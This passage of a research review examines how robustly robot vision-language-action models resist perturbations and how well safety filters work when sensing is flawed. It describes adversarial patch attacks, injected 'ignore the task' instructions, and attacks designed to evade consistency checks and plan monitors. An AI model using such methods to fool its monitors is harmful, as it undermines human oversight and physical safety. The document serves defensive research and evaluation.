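The fallback is another problem, because stopping is not always safe. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but an arm that stops halfway through a handover may leave the blade pointing at someone, and opening the gripper would drop the knife. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes a method for training a VLA to keep holding an object when a task is prohibited, for instance when it must not put down a bottle. The VLA learns this response from examples, so the response is not a verified fallback. The method is also meant only for tasks in which holding on is appropriate, whereas a robot handing over a knife should let go once the person has gripped the handle and started to pull.

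## Does trained robustness carry over to changes not seen in training?

When a small verified module can't ensure safety by itself, as when a robot hands someone a knife, safety depends partly on how well training protects the robot's neural networks. Training clearly helps against many of the changes it includes. Researchers who favour training and those who want guarantees mostly disagree about the changes it leaves out. A defence trained on a fixed list of changes is of limited use unless it also helps against the glare, smudges and odd phrasing that nobody listed.

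Trained robustness may or may not carry over to new changes, depending on what the network learned. A network that finds a cup by its shape should cope with many kinds of image noise, including kinds absent from its training, while one that learned only to cancel a particular speckle pattern would do no better in fog. Both would do well on the trained changes, so only a test with changes held out of training can tell them apart.

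### How STRONG-VLA works

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, ran such a test. They defined 28 types of perturbation, 12 of the text and 16 of the image, and kept nine out of training:

- three that add fluent but irrelevant text, such as a description of the room;
- two that swap in near-equivalent words, such as "into" for "in";
- four kinds of image noise that change from frame to frame.

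The 19 trained types include gibberish, look-alike characters, orders to ignore the task, colour changes, steady noise, covered regions, shifts and rotations.

Each graded change has a severity between 0 and 1. For text, severity is the amount of corrupted or inserted text divided by the length of the instruction, so adding 12 junk characters to a 48-character instruction gives 0.25. For a covered region, it is the share of the image that is covered. For a rotation, it is the angle divided by the largest angle allowed.

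Training has two stages. The first starts with text changes and then moves on to images, because a model that interprets its instruction reliably can use it for guidance as the images get worse. Within each half, the software raises the maximum severity in three phases and perturbs a growing share of the examples. The second stage uses only clean demonstrations, with a tenth of the learning rate and 8,000 steps instead of 50,000. In the notation used earlier for training:

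θ₁ = the θ that minimises the average of L(f_θ(x + e), a), with e from the curriculum

θ₂ = the θ that minimises the average of L(f_θ(x), a), starting from θ₁

The second objective doesn't include robustness. Any robustness that remains comes from θ₁, where the second stage starts, and survives because that stage is too short and its updates are too small to erase it.

Xie and colleagues separate the stages because they think that joint training, which mixes clean and perturbed examples, gives the model conflicting goals: attending to fine detail in clean examples and ignoring it in perturbed ones. To check this, they compared the directions in which the two goals would change OpenVLA's parameters. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. They measured 0.092 between clean and text-perturbed examples and 0.511 between clean and image-perturbed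 ones. Neither figure shows a conflict, since the first is close to 0 and the second is well above it. Separate stages may still work better, but the reason is less clear than Xie and colleagues suggest.

### What carried over

The table gives OpenVLA's average success rates in percent, including versions of the method with one part removed.

| Changes | Before training | Joint training | First stage only | No rising severity | STRONG-VLA |
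|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text | 47.14 | 65.57 | 60.29 | 62.57 | 68.14 |
| Held-out text | 44.85 | 52.70 | 51.30 | 51.85 | 55.80 |
| Trained images | 47.04 | 51.13 | 45.00 | 46.10 | 51.25 |
| Held-out images | 68.56 | 67.44 | 64.81 | 64.44 | 68.63 |

Success rose by 21 points on trained text changes and by 11 on held-out ones, so about half of the benefit carried over. Most of the held-out gain came from two of the five types, which put a description of the room or of irrelevant objects in front of the instruction. These were similar to a change the model had trained on, which put gibberish in front of the instruction. Success rose by only about four or five points when the instruction used near-equivalent words.

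A trained model can still fail on changes similar to those it saw in training. After the same training, π0 succeeded about 90% of the time when gibberish came before the instruction, but only 18% of the time when a description of the room did.

The held-out image test is weak evidence about whether visual robustness carries over. Before training, OpenVLA succeeded 70.25% of the time on clean images and 68.56% on images with held-out noise. The noise had lowered its success rate by less than two points, so the test had little room to show a gain, and the rate after training was 68.63%. The held-out noise also wasn't very new, since it used the same four formulas as the trained noise, applied afresh to each frame.

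The small gain on trained image changes, just over four points, is more informative. OpenVLA scored 5.5% on randomly cropped images after training, compared with 5.25% before. Training on a change evidently doesn't ensure that the model learns to handle it.

Joint training achieved most of STRONG-VLA's improvement on text and nearly all of it on the image changes seen in training, so exposure to the changes mattered more than the order of the stages. The curriculum helped within the two-stage design, since removing it lowered all four averages.

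The curriculum applies one change at a time, so pairs of changes are also unseen in training. With gibberish and altered colours, training raised OpenVLA's success rate from 12.0% to 61.25%, close to the 64% predicted from its results on each change alone. With gibberish and a covered square, the rate rose from 6.0% to 32.75%, compared with a prediction of about 37%. In these tests, robustness learned separately for words and images mostly held when both were changed at once.

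### The same change at a higher severity

Xie and colleagues also compared their method with RobustVLA, which trains on the most harmful changes it finds, and with BYOVLA, which edits the image. These are OpenVLA's success rates in percent.

| Change | No defence | BYOVLA | RobustVLA | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 31.0 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 69.3 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 0.8 | 1.5 | 60.9 | 1.0 |
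| Rotation | 22.3 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| Shift | 42.9 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Distracting text | 49.3 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 67.3 |

STRONG-VLA did better on four of the five changes but failed almost completely under Gaussian noise, even though it was trained on Gaussian noise. On Xie and colleagues' own benchmark, the same model succeeded 65.0% of the time with this noise. The results differ because their benchmark uses an intermediate level of noise, while the noise in this comparison is more severe, with a standard deviation of 70 brightness levels out of 255. A list of trained changes is therefore of little use for judging a defence unless it also gives their strength.

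The comparison is probably less direct than it looks. Xie and colleagues write that every method ran on the same task instances, but many of their figures for the other defences exactly match those of Guo and colleagues. If Xie's team copied them, differences between the two test set-ups could explain some of the gaps, but are unlikely to explain one as large as 1.0% against 60.9%.

### Results on a physical arm

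Xie and colleagues applied the method to OpenVLA-OFT on a tabletop arm, with two tasks and 10 trials per condition. The table shows the number of successes before and after training.

| Condition | Cube to plate | Carrot to bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 → 6 | 10 → 10 |
| Order to ignore the task, placed first | 1 → 2 | 0 → 10 |
| Gibberish at the end | 1 → 2 | 0 → 10 |
| Colour jitter | 4 → 6 | 2 → 6 |
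| Rotation | 3 → 6 | 8 → 10 |
| Frame-by-frame noise | 4 → 5 | 8 → 9 |

The fall from 8 to 6 on the clean cube task could easily be chance, though the training could also have hurt performance. The difference between the tasks under altered instructions is harder to attribute to chance, since the defence worked every time with the carrot and hardly at all with the cube. Two tasks can't show which result is typical, so the defence needs testing on many. Only the last row tests a change not seen in training, and its gain of two successes in 20 trials is too small to show whether the robustness carries over.

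### Attackers who respond to the defence

Accidental changes don't react to a defence, but an attacker can look for whatever the training missed. The patch training in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* defends against an attack called EDPA by adjusting only the visual encoder. If E is the new encoder, E₀ the original, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch, training minimises the average of

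½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged. The second pulls the features of patched images towards those of clean images. The rest of the VLA needs no retraining, because it still receives the kind of features it learned to use.

Averaged over four sets of LIBERO tasks, the defence raised OpenVLA's success under EDPA patches from zero to 34.2% and lowered its success on clean inputs by about 1.5 percentage points. The defence also helped against two older patch attacks that were not used in training. Success rose from 2.6% to 21.7% against one and from 2.6% to 38.6% against the other, a larger gain than against EDPA itself.

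A possible reason is that the attacks exploit the same weakness. All three produced patches that look somewhat like robot arms. The researchers suspect that the encoder overfitted to the appearance of arms, which fill much of the image in its training data. If so, training against one such patch would help against the others, but not against a patch that works differently.

Later evidence fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues, who reused encoder weights across tasks, also tested the EDPA defence directly on OpenVLA, using LIBERO tasks with varying goals. With this defence, the success rate was 60.4% under EDPA patches but only 2.8% under patches from a different attack. With SARF, another trained defence, the rates were 74.6% and 73.0% respectively. SARF comes from the same work as the second attack, so EDPA was the unfamiliar attack in its case. Trained robustness can therefore extend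 to a new attack, but success against one attack doesn't predict success against another.

Robustness carried over to new tasks more readily. Even when Zhang and colleagues transferred the weight change from one set of tasks instead of averaging two, OpenVLA-OFT's success under the original patches rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on tasks with varying goals and from 10.0% to 68.6% on long tasks. Patches optimised against the newly protected models cut these figures to 72.6% and 34.6%. Success fell far more on long tasks, as it had for the model trained on its own tasks.

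An attacker doesn't need to know the whole task in advance. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker saw only the beginning of a task, yet a printed patch cut a physical arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. Compressing or blurring the image hardly helped in simulation. The researchers tested no trained defence, but this kind of attack would be difficult for one because the attacker designs the patch after training, for a scene the developer may never have seen.

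In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) present a defence that doesn't train on attacks. The patches they examined either created the appearance of a second robot or suppressed the features of the real one. Their software uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, estimates from the VLA's visual features where the model locates it, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Attacks they designed to escape this check did less damage to the robot's task. This is an advantage over a trained defence with gaps that an attacker can exploit at full strength, but the check is built for attacks that disturb how the model perceives the arm. CertVLA's guarantee covers patches of any design up to a certain size.

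### Whether reasoning before acting helps

Some newer VLAs reason before they move, which might help them tolerate errors in the input. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compared OpenVLA-OFT, which has no reasoning step, with DeepThinkVLA, which first writes a plan in words, and RD-VLA, which repeatedly refines an internal list of numbers. None had been specially trained to resist these attacks. The figures are success rates in percent on LIBERO.

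| Condition | No reasoning | Written plan | Internal refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Random noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| Worst change found in ten steps | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |

The model with internal refinement was by far the most fragile. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the encoder and in the result the refinement settles on. To test whether each round of refinement magnifies the error, they varied the number of rounds. If errors compounded as they had estimated, going from 8 rounds to 12 would have doubled the effect on the robot's action, but the effect rose by only 0.5%.

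The written plan doesn't seem to explain DeepThinkVLA's resistance to noise. Switching the plan off changed success under noise by 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The study has only one model of each design, and the three differ in size, training data and how they produce actions. It shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that internal refinement is fragile in general.

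A monitor can inspect a written plan. Trinh and colleagues found that checking the plan against the instruction caught crude tampering almost perfectly, but did no better than chance once the attacker took the check into account. Changes to the image were also hard to catch, because they affected the plan and the movement together.

The study also shows that a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. When the software searched for a harmful image change in a single step, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for DeepThinkVLA. With ten steps, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 18.2%, below DeepThinkVLA's.

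### The reply from those who favour training

Researchers who favour training can answer that most of these failures come from narrow training data and older models. OpenVLA, the main model in the STRONG-VLA and EDPA experiments, dates from 2024. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the newer π0.5 scored 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, against 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. NEO-VLA has since scored higher. If robustness keeps improving as base models do, using a better model may matter more than adding a special defence.

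Model size alone doesn't explain these scores. The same work presents a model with 56 million parameters that did about as well overall as one version of OpenVLA-OFT, which has billions. But the smaller model's success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved, which isn't visible in its total score.

New models can also have new weak points. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that, on LIBERO-Plus, its model did worst with changed lighting (53.5%) and changed backgrounds (55.6%). OpenVLA-OFT had done well with both and worst with changed starting poses and cameras. A developer who tested only for OpenVLA-OFT's weaknesses would have missed those of the newer model.

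*PerturBot* (2026) directly supports the case for wider data. Two of its three kinds of training perturbation raised a fine-tuned π0.5's success from 42% to 68%, with a margin of about 13 points either way. But each kind of training seems to mostly repair its own weakness. Visual perturbations raised the model's score for using visual information from 0.28 to 0.51, while its language score only rose from 0.24 to 0.26. The other two kinds showed the same pattern for language and action. So wider data works, but seemingly by leaving fewer changes untrained. That is a good reason to collect it, but also why people who want guarantees remain unconvinced.

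### What would settle the dispute

A decisive test would hold out whole families of changes and confirm that they harm a model without robustness training. For example, a developer could train on noise, colour changes and covered regions, but on nothing that moves the image, and then test with shifted and rotated cameras. STRONG-VLA's held-out image noise would fail both requirements. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) recommends measuring robustness to perturbations separately from the ability to do new tasks, training further on the weaknesses found, and then testing again on held-out scenarios. The second test needs held-out scenarios because repeatedly training on the failures from one test set eventually turns that set into training data.

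Such tests also need about 1,600 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% at the usual significance level. Running that many is feasible in simulation but very slow on a physical arm.

Attackers should design their attacks after the defence is fixed, with full knowledge of it and at least as much computing time as was used to attack the undefended model. Tests should include more than one kind of attack, as the EDPA defence's 60.4% and 2.8% show. A strong result would still be evidence only about the attacks tried, but it would answer the most common objection to trained defences.

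Finally, researchers need shared severity levels. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, 2026) offers 19 perturbations and a condition that applies all of them at once, and *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) uses image corruptions from LIBERO-Plus at fixed severity levels. But results often remain hard to compare. Under the same kind of attack and on the same set of tasks with varying goals, OpenVLA with the EDPA defence had a success rate of 26.1% in the EDPA developers' test and 60.4% in Zhang and colleagues' test. If every team reported success at several agreed levels, STRONG-VLA's 65.0% and 1.0% under Gaussian noise would be two points on one curve, and a developer could see the noise level between them at which the defence fails.

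## Do outside checks still work when sensing is wrong?

Trained robustness has gaps, and a safety filter can make the remaining failures harmless only if it has the correct positions of obstacles. In most systems for VLAs, the filter also gets this information from cameras, so its guarantee covers only the scene as the sensors measure it. If the sensors miss a glass or put it in the wrong place, the filter can allow a movement that breaks it.

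### What a wrong distance does

In the earlier example, a robot had to stay at least 0.1 m from an obstacle. With a gain of 2 per second, the filter limits its speed to

v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.1)

where d is the measured distance. If the obstacle is 0.3 m away but the sensor reads 0.5 m, the filter permits 0.8 m/s when the correct limit is 0.4 m/s.

If the sensor keeps overestimating the distance by 0.2 m, a robot that keeps driving forward will hit the obstacle. At the moment of contact, the reading is 0.2 m and the filter still permits 0.2 m/s. A constant error smaller than the 0.1 m safety distance would use up part of that distance without causing a collision. If the sensor misses the obstacle completely, the formula has no distance to use, so the filter sets no speed limit.

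The proofs for AEGIS and for Hafez and colleagues' reachability check assume that sensing is correct. Several tests of filters also leave out part of the sensing. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, Wilkinson and colleagues supplied the correct obstacle labels, and *WBAG* (2026), which presents another whole-arm filter, took the objects' identities from the simulator. This is a fair way to compare how well filters correct movements, but a robot in a kitchen would have worse information.

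### How exact the sensing must be

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) started with a filter that had perfect information and then added errors. The filter copies the simulator's current state and runs the VLA's next action chunk in the copy. If the chunk breaks a safety rule, for instance by pushing an uninvolved object more than 5 mm, the filter tries 15 other chunks from the same VLA and picks the one with the fewest violations. If every chunk is unsafe, it also tries two simple lifting movements.

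With exact information, the filter raised the share of safe episodes for π0.5 from 70.5% to 94.0% on long LIBERO tasks. It also raised the share by 15.7 and 25.7 percentage points on two sets of LIBERO-Plus tasks, where the VLA's inputs had changed. So an outside check can protect a fragile model, as supporters of such checks argue, when the check is given the true state.

Bolla then shifted the object positions at random. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 34% of the gain on the long tasks and 70% on tasks that vary the objects' arrangement. The filter was this sensitive partly because of the strict 5 mm rule. Large errors made some objects appear to have moved too far already, so the filter could no longer detect new violations. Without this effect, the losses were 21% and 39%. A filter that only has to keep the gripper 10 cm from a glass would tolerate much larger errors.

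Sensing errors made the filter worse at choosing safe replacements before they made it worse at recognising unsafe chunks. At a median error of 2.35 mm, it still scored 0.95 at recognising unsafe chunks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it chose a safe replacement in only 61% of the cases where one existed, down from 100%.

The median error was also a poor guide to how much safety fell. A network that estimated positions from pixels had a median error of 0.56 mm on objects other than the target, but one estimate in ten was off by at least 3.4 mm. The share of safe episodes was 6.5 percentage points lower with this network than with random errors of about the same median, so a developer needs to know how large a sensor's rare errors are.

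### Noise, delay and crowding on a humanoid

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, May 2026) tests what happens when a filter's information is noisy or late. SPARK is a benchmark for humanoid safety filters. The researchers used one task, in which a simulated Unitree G1 reaches for goals among fixed obstacles, and ran episodes of 2,000 steps. They altered the distances just before the filter used them and left the simulated world unchanged. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, presumably in metres, and the delays were up to 10 steps.

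Noise most degraded the potential field method (PFM), which steers the robot as if obstacles repelled it. Even low and medium noise sharply increased its collisions and its distance from the goal. The control barrier function (CBF) and the sublevel safe set method (SSS) stayed fairly stable, while the sliding-mode method (SMA) became moderately less safe. The safe set algorithm (SSA) did not become less safe under noise.

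Delay changed the ranking of the filters. PFM had the fewest collisions, and SSA had the most at the longest delay. A filter that works well with noisy distances may therefore work badly with delayed ones, so a developer has to test both.

The researchers also varied the number of obstacles. The table shows the number of time steps in which the robot was in collision.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
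|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |

These collisions occurred without added sensing errors. In some runs, the filter found no action that satisfied all the constraints. Three filters had fewer collisions with 30 obstacles than with 15, so chance probably affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues call the noise and delay results preliminary, and a single task can't show which filter is best in general.

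*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed in October that attackers can exploit weaknesses in humanoid robots' safety filters to cause collisions, in simulation and on a physical robot.

### When the filter relies on the model it checks

Even accurate sensors don't make a filter independent if it uses the VLA to interpret the scene. The attention-guided filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (June 2026) does this to decide which object the arm may touch. A separate segmentation model outlines every movable object, and depth measurements place an ellipsoid around each one. The filter then looks at one small part of π0.5, an attention head that tends to concentrate on the object the arm is about to approach. For each object i, it calculates

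attention density = attention on object i / visible area of object i

with both quantities added up over recent frames. Dividing by the area prevents a large object from winning just because it fills more of the image. The object with the highest density is the target, and the filter treats everything else as an obstacle. If the lead over the second-highest object is too small, the filter treats the target as an obstacle too.

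Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the filter can update its choice at every step. The comparison filter received one obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it. The results are averages over four sets of tasks, given as percentages of episodes.

| | No filter | Position fixed at start | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, stationary obstacle | 82.3 | 20.8 | 27.4 |
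| Collision, moving obstacle | 76.3 | 70.8 | 26.9 |
| Completed without collision, stationary | 15.8 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| Completed without collision, moving | 21.4 | 25.5 | 55.8 |

The attention-guided filter's large advantage with moving obstacles probably comes mostly from tracking them, which a filter could also do without the VLA's attention. With stationary obstacles, it did slightly worse than the filter given their true position.

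The attention shows where the VLA is heading, which may not be where the user wants it to go. If π0.5 mistakes a wine glass for the cup, its attention will probably concentrate on the glass. The filter would then remove the glass from the list of obstacles as the arm moves towards it.

A patch could cause the same failure. *DRIFT* (2026) found that one small region of the image received 1.7% of π0's attention from the word "bowl" without a patch and between 28% and 33% with one. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenVLA in simulation with patches that draw attention away from the task, and the model failed every time. Training the visual encoder to resist such patches lowered the failure rate to 28.6% on average. On a physical arm, the same training raised success under attack from 23.0% to 65.0%.

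Neither team tested a filter, and the effect would depend on where the attention went. If it went to an empty part of the table, no object would get clearly more attention than the others, and the filter would treat the whole scene as obstacles. The robot would probably get stuck without hitting anything. If the attention went to a hazard, the filter could stop keeping the robot away from it.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) found a similar problem in a driving VLA. It tested a monitor that looked for changes in the model's written explanations. Under severe image noise, the monitor caught only 63.3% of failures, because the model kept producing fluent explanations while its planned path was wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that monitors and planners can also share sensors or clocks, so separate software alone doesn't make them independent.

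### Hazards that distance cannot describe

Some safety rules can't be expressed as a distance. A robot can spill a drink without touching anything else, put a heavy pan on a fragile surface, or knock over a stack by pulling out the wrong block. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to build a filter that follows rules stated in ordinary words. They call it latent because it works on a network's internal description of the scene.

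Let h(s) be negative when state s breaks the rule. The filter learns to estimate

V(s) = the smaller of h(s) and the highest V(next state) that any action can achieve

V is the worst safety value the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe. A negative V means the robot will break the rule whatever it does. The filter estimates the same quantity for each proposed action and lets the action through only if the estimate is above a small margin. Otherwise, it searches for a similar action that passes.

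The experiments in August 2026 were narrower than this aim, because every rule still depended on a distance, such as "avoid the milk box" or "grasp the red cube". On a grasping task, the filter lowered the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but success fell from 100% to 40%. On a wiping task, it lowered the collision rate only from 84% to 72%, and the robot wiped 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. With exact object positions instead of images, the wiping task's collision rate fell to 48%, so poor sensing accounts for some of the remaining collisions. Each result comes from 50 scenes.

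The filter also processes images and rules through π0.5's encoder. In these experiments, simple task controllers chose the robot's actions, so the filter and the policy did not share a network. If a developer used the filter to protect π0.5, the two would share one, and a single patch could cause errors in both.

For rules about spilling or toppling, someone also has to define h. Tabbara and colleagues asked 11 vision-language models whether images showed a broken rule. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of the violations, although it classified 95.2% of the safe images correctly. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the violations but wrongly flagged almost two-thirds of the safe images. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were not tested and may do better. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter gives no guarantee.

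### How a correction can confuse the model

A filter can also cause a failure when it works as intended. In pushing the arm away from an obstacle, it can move the arm to a position that the VLA's demonstrations never included. The camera images from that position are unfamiliar input, so the VLA's next action is less reliable.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in November on a physical arm, with an obstacle on the direct path in every trial. Its method, InteR-VLA, trains the policy on several ways of doing each task. In one version, people demonstrated curved and sideways paths without obstacles in the way. In another, they demonstrated different ways around an obstacle. All policies had the same number of demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of 20 trials in which the robot finished without a collision. GR00T N1.5 is a VLA from NVIDIA.

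| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct path | Yes | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Ways around an obstacle | Yes | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

The filter prevented every collision in the 240 filtered trials behind this table, using obstacle positions from an ordinary colour-and-depth camera. This is strong evidence that a filter can work with real sensors when nothing disturbs them. But π0.5 almost never finished the task with only direct-path demonstrations. Varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, even when they didn't include the obstacle.

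The policies still needed the filter to avoid collisions reliably. With the filter off on the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of trials after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on ways around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. A developer who relies on training alone will probably get collisions, while filtering alone will probably leave tasks unfinished.

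These results also show why false alarms matter. If glare makes the filter detect an obstacle that isn't there, the correction can push the robot into a position from which the VLA can't finish the task.

### Allowing for measurement error

People who favour filters reply that engineers have long known that sensors are imperfect, and that a filter can allow for this. If the distance reading is never wrong by more than e, the filter can assume the worst:

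v ≤ 2 × (d − e − 0.1)

With e = 0.2 m and a reading of 0.5 m, the limit is 0.4 m/s, which is correct for an obstacle that is really 0.3 m away. But the robot also slows down when the reading is right, and then stops 0.3 m from the obstacle instead of 0.1 m. An arm with this margin could not pick up a cup next to a glass.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a general version of this idea, and *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a Segway with an onboard stereo camera. To allow for error in the estimated position, some later methods check that position and add a safety term, which can be too small when the error is large. Others look for one action that is safe for every position the robot might be in. That can leave a robot stuck in front of an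 obstacle, because steering left, for example, is safe from only some of those positions.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its filter assumes the worst case for how the danger will develop if the robot does nothing, but uses the estimated position to decide which way to steer. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a small neural network. In 1,000 simulated drone flights with a large position error, an ordinary barrier function allowed collisions in 17.7%, and neither new filter allowed any.

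On a physical four-legged robot, the ordinary filter kept the robot safe in 7 of 10 trials and the network version in all 10, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm and set the filter's error limit to cover both. The experiment therefore shows how a filter can use a known error limit, but not how to find that limit for a camera in a kitchen. The network version has no formal guarantee, and the other version guarantees safety only when an extra check succeeds.

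*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) shows one way to calculate the limit. While the robot is running, a verifier finds the range of positions that the vision network could output if an attacker changed each pixel by up to a given amount. The filter then picks an action that accounts for this whole range. In a simulated aircraft taxiing test, the method took 0.032 seconds per step and kept the aircraft on the runway under an attack that made it leave the runway without the filter. But the images had only 8 by 16 pixels, and the method has the usual limitations of verification.

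A margin also does not help when the detector misses an obstacle. A known error rate does not protect against an attacker, who can choose when the sensor fails. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, notes that earlier guarantees for such monitors assume either no error or random error.

### Separate sensors and stopping

A better protection against missed objects is a sensor that doesn't share the camera's weaknesses, such as FEARL's laser scanner. Some protections don't depend on perceiving the scene. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists mechanical limits and independently enforced limits on speed or force as barriers that don't rely on the learned policy. It proposes reporting the share of critical hazards that have at least one such barrier. A force limit reduces the danger when a robot fails to detect someone's hand, but it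 can't detect that a cup is full of hot coffee.

The robot can also stop when its sensors disagree, though it may only need to slow down. In the earlier example, if a camera reads 0.5 m and a laser reads 0.3 m, using the smaller value gives the correct speed limit of 0.4 m/s. Neither approach works if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

Stopping can also come too late. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a VLA that stopped when a monitor raised an alarm. In one setting, 22.22% of runs were still unsafe and only 5.56% completed the task. The alarm came from a learned safety measure, not from disagreeing sensors, but a robot that stops when its sensors disagree would also need enough time and a safe position to stop in.

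### Testing the model and the filter together

Settling the dispute requires knowing how often the same disturbance defeats both the VLA and its filter. Ghosh and colleagues disturbed only the filter, while Bolla's LIBERO-Plus test changed the VLA's inputs and gave the filter perfect information. A test could settle the question by sending the same altered images to both and recording, for each episode, whether the VLA proposed a dangerous action and whether the filter missed the danger.

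Suppose a disturbance makes the VLA head for an obstacle in 30% of episodes and makes the filter miss that obstacle in 20%. If the failures are independent, both happen in 6% of episodes. If the filter fails only when the VLA does, both happen in 20%. Separate tests would give 30% and 20% in either case, so a developer can only estimate the collision rate by testing the VLA and the filter together.

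Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) show in *When Delay Meets Drift* how misleading it can be to test camera changes and delays separately, although they tested π0.5 without a filter. They moved the main camera around the scene, delayed the model's actions, and used the same 200 starting situations for each combination. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot pushed an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or pressed too hard on something.

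| | No added delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal camera | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Camera moved by 60° | 21.5 | 58.5 |

The delay added 3.5 points with the normal camera but 37 points with the moved one. Combining the moved camera with a delay of even 200 ms was significantly worse than expected from their separate effects, and π0.5 takes about that long to compute a chunk on an ordinary graphics card.

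A filter could prevent many of these violations, or it could fail along with the model if it used the same delayed images. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Researchers already have most of what they need for a joint test, since SafeLIBERO provides the obstacles and LIBERO-Plus provides the image changes. The test should compare a filter that has its own range sensor with one that uses the VLA's attention. The difference between their collision rates would show how much independent sensing helps.

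## What it would take to certify the whole robot

A joint test of a VLA and its filter would give a collision rate, but someone would still have to decide whether the robot may work next to people. Engineers, statisticians and regulators all speak of certifying a robot, and they mean different things by it:

- a mathematical certificate, which proves a limit under stated assumptions;
- statistical evidence from trials, which limits how often the robot fails in conditions like those of the trials;
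- approval, in which a regulator or testing body accepts a whole machine for a use.

A robot can have a proof, a measured failure rate or an approval without the other two. In CertVLA's physical test, three successful runs under attack had a certificate at every step, but ten trials are too few to establish a failure rate, and nobody had approved the arm for work. In the InteR-VLA experiments, the safety filter prevented every collision in 240 trials. That supports a collision rate below about 1.2% for those arms and obstacles, but the arms had neither a proof nor an approval. An arm in a locked cage can get approval for factory work even if it often drops things, because nobody is within reach.

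### What trials without a failure can show

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with such a run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials, this gives 0.259. A robot that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing ten trials without failing.

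| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. Showing with that confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if none fail, and 473 if one does. Many physical experiments with VLAs use 10 or 20 trials per condition, which is enough to detect a large improvement but far too few to rule out a rare injury.

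For a robot that works all day, the relevant figure is the number of dangerous failures per hour, λ. If λ is constant, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Running around the clock, a single robot would need 342 years, and 1,000 robots would need 125 days. If one dangerous failure occurs, the total rises to 4.7 million hours.

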